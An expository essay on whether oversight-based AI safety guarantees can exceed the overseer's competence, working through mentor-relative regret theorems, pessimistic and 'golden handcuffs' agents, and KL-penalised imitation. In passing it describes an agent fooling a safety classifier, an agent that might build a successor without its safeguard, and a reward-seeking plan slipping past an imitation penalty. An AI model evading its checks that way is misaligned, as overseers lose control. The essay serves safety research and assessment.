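# Can oversight-based safety guarantees exceed the competence of the overseer?

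## What an oversight guarantee claims and how it could exceed the overseer

In AI safety, an overseer is a person or trusted system whose demonstrations, advice, labels or verdicts a safety argument relies on. Examples include a surgeon ready to take over from a surgical robot, a contractor who marks which of two chatbot answers is better, and a small AI model that screens the output of a larger one. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that once a system is in use, the overseer is often just a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer.

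The arrangement is easier to rely on while the overseer knows more than the system. The field of scalable oversight studies the harder case. Amodei and colleagues defined it in 2016 as the problem of making good use of limited human oversight in training. In 2022, Bowman and colleagues narrowed this to supervising systems that may outperform us at most of the relevant skills. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), which cites both definitions, finds no documented case of a frontier AI company using the field's protocols in production. Anyone who wants to rely on these protocols has to work out whether the available theorems, experiments and written arguments show that a system is safer than its overseer or only as safe.

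### Four jobs of an overseer

An overseer's competence can differ across four jobs: acting safely, recognising danger in someone else's action, comparing two answers or performances, and checking one small step. A passenger who has never learned to drive cannot take the wheel, but can shout when the car drifts towards a cyclist, tell which of two drivers gave the better ride, and confirm that the handbrake is off. A driver who never goes out on freezing nights can have thirty accident-free years and still not recognise black ice when a learner steers onto it.

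Experiments have separated these jobs. In *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017), a human watched an AI agent learn three Atari games and blocked every move that would lead to an outcome the researchers had declared catastrophic, such as steering the Pong paddle close to the bottom of the screen. After four and a half hours, a classifier trained on the human's decisions took over the blocking. In Pong and Space Invaders, the agent learned to play well with no catastrophes. In Road Runner, where the dangers were more varied, deaths per frame fell from 0.005 to 0.0001 but not to zero. The human needed no skill at the games, partly because the researchers chose only catastrophes that could be averted at the last moment. Spotting the mistake that loses a point at Pong takes a much better understanding of the game, because it may happen hundreds of frames before the point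 is lost.

Like the black-ice driver, an overseer can also act safely without being able to recognize danger. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, note that a mentor (an overseer who acts, or shows the right action, when the agent asks) may avoid some very dangerous sequences of actions only because they are complicated and unfamiliar. If an AI system proposed one, the same mentor might see nothing wrong with it. An argument that needs a mentor who behaves safely may therefore fail if someone reuses it with a mentor who has to spot danger.

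The standard example comes from *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017). People watched pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better clip in each pair. About an hour of this feedback taught a simulated robot to do a backflip, which a person would struggle to demonstrate by controlling the robot's joints. To allow for careless judges, the method assumes a 10% chance that any given answer is random.

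In *Hard2Verify* (2025), three AI models wrote solutions to hard mathematics problems and then graded their own steps, with human annotators as the reference. Every model graded a larger share of steps correctly than it had written correctly, with exceptions on only a few problems. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), however, models recognized poor answers more reliably than they could point out the flaws to a human, and the difference showed no trend.

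Someone who is better at checking work than at doing it may still be a poor checker. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, taught language models invented facts and found that the models learned to confirm a fact before they could state it. When the researchers then changed a fact, the models switched to stating the new answer but kept confirming the old one as well.

### Heaven or Hell

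Here, a guarantee is a theorem or explicit argument that derives a bound on harm from stated premises. Many guarantees bound regret, the gap between the learner's performance and that of a stated comparison policy (a rule for choosing actions). Regret is a suitable measure when the learner can recover its losses. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) use the word catastrophe only for an error that cannot be repaired, such as a self-driving car's crash, which the car cannot make up for however well it drives afterwards. A trap is a state from which the agent can no longer reach high long-run reward.

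A puzzle that Plaut and colleagues call "Heaven or Hell" shows most clearly why a learner needs some outside source of safety. An agent must choose between two irreversible actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. It can't tell which is which from anything it observes beforehand.

Suppose the reward is 1 per step in heaven and 0 otherwise, and the agent picks the left action with probability p. Its expected regret over T steps, compared with a policy that knows where heaven is, is (1 − p)T if heaven is on the left and pT if it is on the right. These add up to T, so at least one of them is T/2 or more for any p. Greater intelligence does not help, because the agent has no information about where heaven is. A third action that does nothing would help only an agent that already knew it was harmless, and an agent that kept choosing it would never reach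 heaven.

*End-to-End Policy Gradient Method for POMDPs and Explainable Agents* (2023) uses an older maze of the same name as a test. Heaven and hell again swap places at random, but one tile reveals where heaven is, so an agent that visits the tile and remembers what it saw chooses correctly. If the tile is replaced by a mentor who points the right way with probability q, an agent that follows the advice no longer has to guess at random, but it is wrong as often as the mentor. Its expected regret is (1 − q)T, exactly what the mentor's would be alone.

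An agent cannot safely replace advice with persistent trial and error. Cohen and colleagues studied "asymptotically optimal" agents, which in any computable environment eventually do as well as is still possible from wherever they are. They proved that if the true environment offers no route to near-maximal reward forever, such an agent ends up, with probability 1, either destroyed or incapacitated, meaning that it has lost even the ability to get itself destroyed. The agent has to keep trying everything, because if it gave up on a course of action after n attempts, it would ignore a possible environment in which attempt n + 1 leads to near-maximal reward forever. If one of those courses carries a chance of destruction of at least ε each time, the chance of surviving n attempts is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which shrinks to zero as n grows.

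An agent trapped in a state where every action is equally bad still counts as asymptotically optimal, because no available action would do better. A performance guarantee that compares the agent with the ideal only from its current position can therefore hold even after a catastrophe.

Plaut and colleagues group the ways around the problem into three: assume that the agent can recover from every error, give it enough prior knowledge to avoid the bad ones, or let it ask for help. They write that their own agent, which can ask a mentor for help, is not immune to the problem, and that the mentor complements the other assumptions where those may fail.

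### Relative and absolute guarantees

An overseer-relative guarantee has the form

P(the system causes a catastrophe) ≤ P(the overseer would have caused one) + δ,

where δ is some small number. An absolute guarantee bounds the left-hand side by a number that does not depend on the overseer's own record.

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) gives a clear example of a relative guarantee. Each step has a probability of passing without catastrophe, the product of these probabilities is the chance of getting through all T steps, and regret is the mentor's product minus the agent's. The goal is for regret to approach zero as T grows, which is demanding because it concerns total risk rather than average risk per step. But a mentor who is 99.99% safe on every step has only about a 37% chance of avoiding catastrophe over 10,000 steps, and an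 agent with zero regret has the same chance. The guarantee allows the agent to do better than its mentor but gives no reason to expect that it will.

A system may also exceed its overseer either in performance, by scoring higher or solving harder problems, or in safety, by causing fewer catastrophes than the overseer would have caused or let through. The Pong agent of Saunders and colleagues showed a gain in performance, because it mastered a game at which its overseer needed no skill. It avoided catastrophes because the overseer could tell when it was about to enter the forbidden zone. In Road Runner, the system was arguably less safe than its human overseer, because the agent found situations that fooled the classifier used in place of the human. People often cite a gain in performance as though it were a gain in safety, but the two need separate evidence.

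### What makes a guarantee circular

Some guarantees reach a conclusion that sounds absolute, such as that the agent almost never causes a disaster, by assuming that the mentor never causes one. The theorem is valid, but the guarantee is circular in that its safety conclusion restates the assumption that the mentor already avoids disaster. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) states that its safety guarantees depend on the mentors never causing the bad event in question. Cohen and colleagues likewise remark that there would be no point in handing exploration over to a mentor who could not be trusted to avoid such an event.

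The word is descriptive and need not be a criticism. It is a real achievement to make a machine as safe as a careful surgeon when it works all night and rarely has to ask for help, and proving that no safety is lost can be hard. But the theorem cannot support the claim that the machine is safer than the surgeon. The premise may also be harder to satisfy than it looks. *Golden Handcuffs* points out that each mentor inherits the past actions of other policies, and even a pilot with a spotless record may crash after taking over a plane that someone else has put into a dive.

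Problems arise when people overlook the premise. Safety engineers write safety cases, which set out the evidence and argument that a system is safe to operate. *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, by Greenwell, Knight and colleagues, warns that logical fallacies in the argument may undermine the safety claim. A recent example involves Google DeepMind's case that its models are not capable of scheming, or covertly pursuing their own aims. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) objects that the case assumes oversight of AI systems is at least as strong and effective as oversight of human employees, a baseline that is "asserted, not demonstrated". The review also doubts that the comparison holds, because AI systems work faster than employees, produce more than people can realistically review, and run as many copies with the same weights,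 which may all fail in the same way.

### Two intuitions that pull apart

Suppose a teacher has never shown, mentioned or forbidden a certain action, and that action is harmless in one possible world and lethal in another. If the teacher's lessons are the same in both worlds, a learner that has only those lessons to go on will behave the same way in both, however it is trained. It can refuse to do anything it was not taught, but then it is at best as safe as what the teacher taught it. On this view, a student could be safer than its teacher only if it had information it has no way to get.

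People can often verify solutions they could not have found themselves. The essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives the example of a sudoku, which may take an hour to solve but a minute to check. In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, the alignment researcher Jan Leike observes that checking whether a reported bug is real is much easier than finding it. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) bases a research programme on the explicit assumption that, for many tasks, evaluating outcomes is easier than producing the right behaviour. If so, the overseer's own ability would not limit what can be overseen, because users could train agents to do tasks they cannot do themselves, then use those agents to help evaluate still harder work.

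Both intuitions are sound, but they concern different limitations. The sudoku solver has all the facts and only needs to search for the solution, while the agent facing heaven and hell lacks a fact that searching can't provide. A weak overseer can therefore help a great deal when the danger would show up in something it inspects, but it can't help when the danger depends on information nobody has given it.

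In practice, a learner seldom has only its teacher's lessons. A model that has read chemistry textbooks may know which cleaning products give off poison gas when mixed, and an instruction not to hurt anyone then covers a danger its teacher never heard of. *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* traces optimism about checking to a class of problems whose solutions are easy to verify by definition. Safety claims are often harder to verify. Confirming one bug is easy, but confirming that a program contains none is hard, and "this plan is safe" resembles the claim that there are no bugs. An AI helper that searches hard and reports honestly would narrow this gap, but the guarantee would then also depend on the assumption that the helper does both.

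### Questions for an assessor

Someone who has to decide what a guarantee is worth can ask the following, in this order.

1. What does it bound, and against whom? A bound on lost reward is not a bound on catastrophe, and a comparison that starts from wherever the agent has ended up overlooks traps.
2. Where does the argument need a competent overseer, at which of the four jobs, and what evidence shows that this overseer can do that job?
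3. What remains of the conclusion if the overseer causes or misses a catastrophe one time in a thousand instead of never?
4. Does the system exceed its overseer in performance, in safety or in both?
5. What happens to the overseer's errors? The learner may copy them, average them out or learn to exploit them, and averaging works only on independent errors, not on shared errors that recur on the same inputs.
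6. If the argument builds a stronger overseer out of weaker ones, what must each weak part still get right, and does that hold as the system grows more capable?
7. If some of the safety comes from elsewhere, such as a default action, a formal specification or another AI system, who has checked that source?

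## Finding the assumption about the mentor in agents that ask for help

A theorem about an overseer usually makes several assumptions about that person, and the one that safety depends on may not be the most prominent. The work of Plaut and colleagues on agents that ask for help is an example. Their first paper (ICML 2025) deals with an agent whose only aim is to avoid catastrophe. Their extension (*Journal of Machine Learning Research*, 2026) covers agents that must also earn reward.

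In the first paper's model, the agent sees an input at each step, such as an X-ray, and either acts or asks the mentor. If asked, the mentor shows the action they would take, and that action goes ahead. The mentor never has to judge an action that the agent proposes. Each action's payoff is its chance of avoiding catastrophe on that step, given that none has happened so far. Because of that condition, the payoffs multiply to the overall chance of avoiding catastrophe even if the steps are not independent. The agent never sees the payoffs, because in real life people find out whether a disaster happened but not how likely it was. It learns only from the mentor's answers.

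Regret can be the plain difference between the mentor's product and the agent's, but the final version of the theorem uses the difference between their logarithms, which is stricter. The plain difference can never exceed the mentor's chance of survival, so if the mentor survives one time in a thousand, even an agent that always causes a catastrophe has a regret of at most 0.001. With logarithms, that agent's regret is infinite. A log regret of 0.1 means that the agent's chance of survival is about 90% of the mentor's, whatever the mentor's chance is.

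Both measures score the mentor on the inputs the agent meets. The benchmark is therefore a mentor who takes over the agent's situation afresh each time, like the pilot handed a plane in a dive, rather than the mentor's own past record.

### Local generalization

An agent that asks less and less often has to reuse old answers. The assumption that makes this possible is called local generalization. Write π(x) for the mentor's action on input x, and μ(x, a) for the payoff of action a on that input. Then for any two inputs x and x′,

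|μ(x, π(x)) − μ(x, π(x′))| ≤ L‖x − x′‖,

where ‖x − x′‖ is the distance between the inputs and L is a constant. The left-hand side is the difference in safety between the mentor's answer for x and the answer the mentor gave for x′, when the agent uses both on x. Plaut and colleagues give the example of a doctor who ignores a 3 mm spot on an X-ray, which suggests that a 3.1 mm spot of the same density in the same place is probably harmless too. If L were 0.01 per millimetre, reusing the answer would add at most 0.001 to the risk.

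This condition concerns the mentor as well as the world, and it requires the mentor to be consistent. A doctor who ignores every spot of any size satisfies it, because π(x) and π(x′) are always the same action and the left-hand side is zero. A doctor who gives good advice on one X-ray and terrible advice on a nearly identical one violates it. Competence matters only indirectly. If the payoff of each action changes smoothly from one input to the next, a mentor who always picks the safest action satisfies local generalization (with 2L in place of L). For a mentor who makes mistakes, local generalization has to be a separate assumption.

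The condition also depends on how the agent describes its situation. If the danger jumps for spots above 3 mm, a description that records only the size in millimetres puts a harmless spot next to a dangerous one, while a better description would place them far apart. The agent doesn't need to have that better description or know L, but it must be able to measure how far the current input is from earlier ones in a space where local generalization holds. Without some such assumption, a single departure from the mentor's action could be fatal. Plaut and colleagues prove that no agent can then avoid catastrophe while asking for help less and less often, even if the mentor's policy is otherwise easy to learn.

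### How the agent decides when to ask

The algorithm combines a standard learning method, Hedge, with a rule for unfamiliar inputs. Hedge keeps a weighted list of policies the mentor might be following. At random moments, the agent asks the mentor what to do, then lowers the weight of every policy that would have chosen a different action. On other steps, it picks a policy with probability proportional to its weight and uses that policy's action as its proposal.

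Before acting, the agent searches its stored answers for the most similar input on which the mentor chose the proposed action. If that input differs from the current one by more than a set threshold, the agent asks the mentor. Suppose a candidate proposes to ignore a 3.1 mm spot. To act without asking, the agent needs a case in which the mentor ignored a spot of about that size. A case in which the mentor ordered a biopsy for a 3 mm spot doesn't count, because the mentor chose a different action.

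Hedge limits how often the agent departs from what the mentor would do, and the threshold limits how much safety is lost each time. By local generalization, an action the mentor chose on an input within distance r of the current one is at most Lr less safe than what the mentor would choose now, so the total loss of safety is at most the number of departures times Lr. When the input is a single number, the bound on departures grows like T^(1/3) and the bound on the loss from each shrinks like T^(−2/3), ignoring constants and logarithms, so the bound on the total loss shrinks like T^(−1/3).

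A longer run can have a smaller total loss, even though losses only add up, because the agent sets its threshold according to the planned length of the run. An agent with a longer run ahead is therefore stricter from the first step.

### A perfect mentor is not enough

Plaut and colleagues also prove that for any algorithm whose questions become a vanishing share of its steps, there are worlds in which its chance of avoiding catastrophe goes to zero as the number of steps T grows. This holds even though the mentor never causes a catastrophe in those worlds.

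An example shows why. The numbers from 0 to 1 are split into equal sections, and the agent chooses between two actions. In each section, a coin toss decides which action is perfectly safe and which is slightly risky. The risk of the wrong action is zero at the edges of a section and rises towards the middle as steeply as local generalization allows. The agent therefore can't use an answer in one section to tell which action is safe in the next.

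Suppose there are 100 million steps, 10,000 questions and a million sections, with L equal to 1. The agent asks no questions in at least 99% of the sections, so it can only guess there, and it is wrong about half the time. It makes about 50 million wrong guesses, each with an average risk of 1 in 4 million, so its chance of survival is about e^(−12.5), or 4 in a million.

In this world the mentor's policy amounts to a million unrelated answers, and no short list of questions can reveal it. The positive theorem rules this out by assuming that the mentor's policy belongs to a class the agent knows and can learn. Either the Littlestone dimension or the VC dimension of the class must be finite. Both are standard measures in learning theory, and they reflect how many arbitrary patterns of answers a class can produce. If only the VC dimension is finite, the inputs must also not be too concentrated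 in any small region. For example, a doctor who orders a biopsy for every spot above some cutoff belongs to a class of VC dimension 1, in which a few answers on either side of the cutoff settle nearly all the others.

Under these conditions, regret and the share of steps on which the agent asks for help both go to zero as T grows. The mentor must follow one fixed policy throughout, so a surgeon who gets careless at night fits the model only if the input includes the time of day.

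### Where the mentor's safety comes in

So far the theorem has required the mentor to be consistent and predictable. A doctor who ignores every spot meets both requirements and is easier to learn from than a good diagnostician.

The theorem's one condition on the mentor's safety is that, on every step, the mentor's action must have at least some minimum chance μ₀ > 0 of avoiding catastrophe. This condition is there to keep the logarithms finite, and it ensures very little safety. The bound on log regret contains the factor 1/μ₀, so lowering μ₀ from 1 to 0.5 only doubles the bound, but a mentor who was only 50% safe on each step would have about a 1 in 1,000 chance of avoiding catastrophe for ten steps.

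Just after defining regret, Plaut and colleagues argue that high-stakes applications should have a mentor who is almost always safe, with μ₀ close to 1. If no such mentor exists, they write, "perhaps that application should be avoided altogether". The proof doesn't use this advice, but anyone who wants to conclude that the agent will probably avoid catastrophe has to assume that the mentor is almost always safe and find evidence for it.

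The safety guarantee has to depend on an assumption about the mentor, because the agent never sees payoffs and so behaves the same way whatever they are. If the mentor always turns left, the agent learns to turn left, and it has almost no regret whether left is safe or usually fatal.

### Carrying the result to irreversible environments

The extension covers Markov decision processes, the standard model of an agent whose current state and action determine the probabilities of its next state. Plaut and colleagues allow traps and infinitely many states, and nobody resets the agent after an error. The agent now has to collect nearly as much reward as the mentor while asking for help less and less often. Their proof has three reductions, each turning a solution to one problem into a solution to a harder one.

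In an example that combines them, the run lasts 10,000 steps, the mentor's policy comes from a class of Littlestone dimension 5, the state is a single number between 0 and 1, and L is 1.

The first reduction starts with an algorithm that predicts the mentor's action at every step and is then told the correct answer. For a class of Littlestone dimension 5, one such algorithm makes at most five wrong predictions, however long it runs. The reduction lowers the number of answers needed by having the agent ask with probability 1 in 10 at each step, or about 1,000 times in 10,000 steps. The algorithm learns only from the steps where the agent asks, and it makes at most five wrong predictions on them. Because those steps are chosen at random, the expected number of wrong predictions over the whole run is at most ten times five, or 50.

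The second reduction accounts for catastrophe. As before, the agent follows the algorithm's prediction in familiar states and asks in unfamiliar ones. With a threshold of 0.001, each of the 50 departures from the mentor's action adds at most 0.001 to the risk, for a total of at most 0.05. The agent has to ask more questions, because covering the range from 0 to 1 at intervals of 0.001 takes on the order of 1,000 questions for each available action. The ICML paper proved a result of this kind for Hedge, whereas this reduction works with any suitable learning algorithm.

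The third reduction leaves the agent unchanged and shows that it also earns nearly as much reward as the mentor. An agent can earn less either by ending up in worse states than the mentor or by acting worse in the states it reaches. The second kind of loss is easier to bound. To bound the first, the proof relies on the agent's behaviour not depending on the payoffs. The bound of 0.05 therefore holds for every payoff function that satisfies local generalization, including ones that represent the chance of landing in a particular set of states. This limits how much the states the agent reaches can differ from those the mentor reaches. If each step earns a reward of at most 1, the agent's expected reward falls short of the mentor's by at most 10,001 × 0.05, about 500 out of a possible 10,000.

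This argument requires local generalization to hold for the environment itself. In any state, the mentor's action for a similar state must lead to nearly the same probabilities for what happens next as the mentor's action for the current state.

The extension also helps an assessor by changing the benchmark. Regret now compares the agent with a mentor who starts in the same place and follows their own path, so the mentor's own record becomes the relevant evidence. An agent that enters hell while its mentor enters heaven has a regret of almost 1 per step, but if both enter hell, the regret is still zero.

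Plaut and colleagues write that the algorithm is not ready for practical use. One reason is that it asks too many questions. If the state were described by two numbers instead of one, covering the space at intervals of 0.001 would take about a million questions, a hundred times the number of steps in the run. For a state described by n numbers, the bound on questions over T steps grows like T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). With ten numbers, ignoring constants, the bound falls to one question per ten steps only after 10²² steps. Giving the agent recorded examples at the start could help a great deal, since it would no longer have to explore the whole space by asking.

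The theorem also assumes that the agent can measure unfamiliarity perfectly, which remains an open problem. The leading models of early 2026 were bad at a related skill, noticing when a task lacks necessary information. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) took programming and database tasks and removed key details or made them unclear. Given all the information, the models solved 75–89% of the tasks within three attempts. When they had to notice the gaps and ask a simulated human, they solved 4–24%. Training a smaller model to ask well-aimed questions improved both its questions and its success rate.

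### Ten thousand steps

Even if all these conditions hold, the agent's safety depends on the mentor. The table shows what happens over 10,000 steps with mentors who are equally safe on every step.

| Mentor's safety per step | Mentor's chance of no catastrophe | Chance for an agent with log regret 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99999 | 0.905 | 0.819 |
| 0.9999 | 0.368 | 0.333 |
| 0.999 | 0.000045 | 0.000041 |

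An agent with zero regret relative to the first mentor is fairly safe. One with zero regret relative to the last mentor also meets the guarantee in full, but it avoids catastrophe in only about one run in 22,000.

These mentors are hard to tell apart by watching them. Over 100 steps, even the worst has a 90% chance of making no fatal error. To have a 99% chance of surviving all 10,000 steps, a mentor can fail only about once in a million steps. Showing that with 95% confidence from a track record alone would take about three million steps without a failure. Few human experts have a record that long at anything, so in practice the evidence would have to come from other sources, such as near misses or an understanding of how accidents happen in that line of work.

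Any fallible mentor also creates a tension with the theorem, because the bound on regret improves as T grows while the mentor's chance of survival falls. If the mentor fails with probability p on each step, that chance is about e^(−pT), which goes to zero for any fixed p above zero. In the limit the theorem describes, both the agent and such a mentor are almost certain to fail. The result is reassuring only if the run is long enough for regret to be small and short enough for the mentor to be likely to survive, so p must be far below 1/T.

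The guarantee's dependence on the mentor is easy to miss in a summary. In their ICML slides, Plaut and colleagues conclude that, under the assumptions that make standard online learning possible, their algorithm "avoids catastrophe with high probability". That is true if the mentor does so as well. A few pages earlier, the slides correctly describe the goal as performing nearly as well as the mentor, but someone who reads only the conclusion would mistake a relative guarantee for an absolute one.

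### What the theorem does achieve

None of this is a flaw in the mathematics. Plaut and colleagues can fairly reply that they acknowledge in both papers that the mentor may be suboptimal, and that they define regret against the mentor, so the theorems never promise absolute safety. They also advise using a mentor who is almost always safe, which shows they know the result depends on the mentor. The guarantee becomes circular only when someone assumes that the mentor avoids catastrophe and then presents the agent's safety as a discovery.

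The theorem shows that the agent's total loss of safety relative to the mentor, not just its average loss per step, can go to zero while the agent asks about an ever smaller share of its decisions. This is a substantial result because the difficulty lies in achieving both at once. An agent can trivially match the mentor by letting the mentor make every decision, and it can trivially avoid asking if safety doesn't matter. Earlier guarantees on reward in environments with traps covered only finitely many states, so an agent could in principle ask about each one. Vanessa Kosoy's version lets the agent outperform a suboptimal advisor, but only if the advisor never takes an unsafe action.

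Needing fewer answers also makes it more practical to get better ones. A hospital could not have three senior surgeons supervise every cut a robot makes, but it might have them confer on one decision in a thousand. If the panel's answers are safer than those of the surgeon who would otherwise have operated, the robot may be safer than that surgeon too. The panel would have to answer similar cases consistently, follow a policy simple enough to learn, and be as safe as the hospital needs the robot to be.

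## Checking guarantees that the agent does nothing its mentor would not do

Plaut and colleagues' agents depend on a mentor's answer in one situation being safe in similar ones. Other guarantees depend on precedent. In these, the agent makes its own plans and pursues reward, but it leaves anything that has never happened before to a mentor. That includes any disaster that has never happened, so designers don't have to list the ones they fear.

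Suppose an agent runs a chemical plant where nobody has ever opened the drain valve while the tank was hot. Opening it then might clean the tank or blow it up, and the plant's records don't show which.

### An agent that plans for the worst

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that would leave the valve shut. The agent considers many world-models, each a complete account of how the world responds to actions, and assigns higher probability to those that have predicted well. It selects models from the most probable down until their combined probability reaches a threshold β, say 99%. It then scores each plan by its expected reward under whichever of these models is worst for that plan, and follows the plan with the highest score.

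One of the world-models, the doomsday model, makes the same predictions as the true model until someone opens the valve on a hot tank, then predicts zero reward forever. While the valve stays shut, no amount of experience favours one model over the other. The models the agent ignores have a combined weight below 1 − β, so if the doomsday model has more weight than that, the agent must consider it. In that case, any plan that opens the valve now scores zero, and the agent chooses another plan or, if every plan scores zero, lets the mentor decide.

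Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's chance of ever being the first to cause a given event is at most (1 − β)/w, where w is the weight the agent gave that event's doomsday model at the start. If w is one in a million, guaranteeing a chance below 1% requires a β above 0.99999999. The designers don't need to describe the event, but they must choose β without knowing w for disasters they haven't thought of. The theorem covers only events that a program can detect within the computing limits the designers set for the world-models.

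The agent also defers when a random draw from its beliefs suggests that the mentor would earn much more than the agent's own worst-case estimate. In the long run, the agent earns at least as much as the mentor and can earn more, while its probability of deferring goes to zero. In one example, the mentor flips a fair coin to choose between "heads", worth 1, and "tails", worth 1/2, and the agent learns to choose heads more than half the time. This improves performance without an unprecedented action, because the mentor has already chosen heads many times.

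### Golden Handcuffs

Ebtekar and Cohen's *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (April 2026) describes a simpler agent and proves how fast it learns. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent believes they could fall as low as −L, where L is a large number. Once it is used to rewards near 1, it believes it has little to gain from trying anything new and a lot to lose. It can therefore maximise ordinary expected reward and still be cautious.

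Before each action, the agent estimates the value of its best plan, which is an average of future rewards that gives more weight to earlier ones. If the estimate is −1 or lower, a mentor chooses the action instead. Suppose the agent assigns probability q to receiving a reward of −L at every step from now on. Its best plan is then worth at most 1 − (L + 1)q, which reaches −1 when q is 2/(L + 1). If L is a million, a probability of two in a million is enough for a mentor to take over that step.

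A mentor also takes over at random moments, with probability t^(−1/3) at step t, and stays in control for a stretch of steps. This lets the agent learn from strategies it would not have tried alone. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent's prospects fall noticeably short of the best mentor's on only about T^(2/3) of the first T steps, ignoring constants and a slight increase in the exponent. For a billion steps, that would be a million, or 0.1%. But the comparison starts from the agent's current state, so the bound does not count what the agent has already lost by falling into a trap.

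The safety guarantee comes from a separate result. Let K(E) be the length in bits of the shortest program that can read the record of the agent's actions, observations and rewards and report whether event E has just happened. If L is at least 2^(K(E)+C), where C is a fixed constant, the agent's own planning never causes E before a mentor does. The proof again uses models that match experience so far and then predict disaster. Each extra bit in a model's program halves the weight the agent initially gives that model, so a disaster that takes one more bit to describe requires an L twice as large.

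The full result also covers repeats. The agent's own planning can cause E for the nth time only if

n (log₂(n + 1))² > L / 2^(K(E)+C).

This formula prevents the agent from acting on its own plans until the step number is large enough, because "the agent acts" is an event that has a very short description and happens at every step. If L is just large enough to protect against a disaster that takes 30 more bits to describe than "the agent acts", mentors must take all of the first 2.4 million steps. With 100 more bits, about the information in a dozen typed characters, they must take the first 10²⁶. The expected number of safety handovers over the agent's whole life has a fixed limit, but that limit is proportional to L.

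### Avoiding a disaster and recognising one

The human in the Atari experiments of Saunders and colleagues had to recognise a dangerous move when the agent was about to make it. The mentors in Cohen and Hutter's design and in *Golden Handcuffs* only have to know a safe action when the agent hands over control, and never judge its proposals. A plant operator who has never drained a hot tank, because the routine doesn't call for it, can be a good mentor even if they would have mistakenly approved the agent's request to drain one.

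This advantage is real but limited, because the agent hands control to its mentor when the situation is unfamiliar. If a pump fails in a way nobody has seen before, the operator's routine may no longer be safe, and the operator may have to recognise the danger to find a safe action. Years of uneventful shifts provide little evidence of how the operator would cope, so drills and past emergencies would be a better guide.

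How the disaster is described also matters. In both papers, an event is a property of the record up to the agent's latest action. If the event is "the tank has exploded", the agent hands over control after the explosion. Preventing the explosion requires an event like "the agent takes an action that is likely to make the tank explode". A program that detects this event has to predict explosions, so it will probably be longer and require a larger L.

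### What a mentor's mistake changes

Neither theorem assumes a perfect mentor, because each limits only what the agent does first. The guarantee becomes circular only when someone also assumes a perfect mentor to conclude that the disaster will never happen.

If the mentor occasionally slips, though, the agent can be safer than the mentor acting alone, because the mentor makes fewer decisions. Suppose a mentor has a one in a billion chance of causing the disaster at each step. Over a billion steps alone, the mentor has a 63% chance of causing it. If the agent hands over to the mentor for only 5% of those steps and never causes the disaster before the mentor does, the chance falls to about 5%. This gain depends on the mentor being about as reliable during handovers as at other times. If handovers happened in unfamiliar situations that made a slip 20 times more likely, the gain would disappear.

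After the mentor has caused the event once, Cohen and Hutter's theorem no longer guarantees anything about it. If rewards continue after the event, the doomsday model is wrong and the agent drops it. The formula in *Golden Handcuffs* still offers some protection if L exceeds the minimum. If L is a thousand times the minimum, the agent's own planning cannot cause the event until mentors have caused it 36 times. The agent also hands over control immediately after the first occurrence, and the mentor can then shut it down, but neither protection helps if the first occurrence was a catastrophe.

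The agent can't tell good surprises from bad ones either. Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge that their agent can't achieve outcomes that require superhuman skill no mentor has. The safeguard would rule out a simple way to double the plant's output, just as it rules out the explosion. Ebtekar and Cohen suggest using more adventurous mentors, if formal verification can show that those mentors are safe. However, the safeguard may not prevent a disaster that takes a long program to describe. The agent might also build a successor without the safeguard, and a mentor who took control of the original might be unable to stop the successor.

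### Staying close to an imitation

Developers often use a cheaper substitute for a mentor on call. They train a model to imitate people, then train it further to earn reward while penalising it for departing from the behaviour it learned by imitation. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) describe this as the standard method for leading language models and show that it can produce an agent much less safe than the people it imitates.

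The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two policies P and Q, KL(P‖Q) is the average of ln(P(a)/Q(a)) over the actions a that P takes, where P(a) and Q(a) are the probabilities that the policies give to a. It measures, in nats, how strongly P's actions would show an observer that P, not Q, was acting. If P always does something that Q does with probability q, the divergence can be as low as ln(1/q) nats, so 10 nats is enough to make a one-in-22,000 behaviour certain.

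Unlike ordinary distance, KL divergence does not obey the triangle inequality. Two policies can both be close to a third and still be infinitely far apart. Suppose the plant operator never opens the valve on a hot tank, but the imitation, trained on limited data, opens it with a probability of 1 in 1,000. The operator's divergence from the imitation is only 0.001 nats. An agent that behaves exactly like the imitation has a divergence of zero from it. But the agent's divergence from the operator is infinite, because the agent sometimes opens the valve and the operator never does.

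Cohen and colleagues prove that an ideal imitator has a more serious version of this problem. Their imitator considers every computable model of the operator and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. If a simple event, such as snow at the plant, has never happened, each model has a twin that makes the same predictions until the first snowfall and then predicts whatever plan would earn nearly the most reward. The twin's program needs only Δ extra bits to describe the snowfall, the reward and one number used in searching for the plan. The twin therefore starts with at least 2^(−Δ) of the original model's weight, and observations before the first snowfall cannot reduce that fraction.

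When the snow comes, the imitator still gives the reward-seeking plan a probability of at least about 2^(−Δ). The agent can therefore adopt that plan for a penalty of about Δ bits (0.7Δ nats), even if no human operator would ever follow it. Data can't rule out the twin, just as they can't rule out the doomsday model. But the pessimistic agent avoids actions that the doomsday model predicts will end in disaster, whereas the twin lets a reward-seeking agent go ahead with its plan.

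More training data barely helps, because the penalty depends on how simple the new event is, not on how much the imitator has seen. The simplest event that has yet to happen becomes more complex over time, but more slowly than any computable function that grows without limit. Cohen and colleagues point to self-driving cars, which keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

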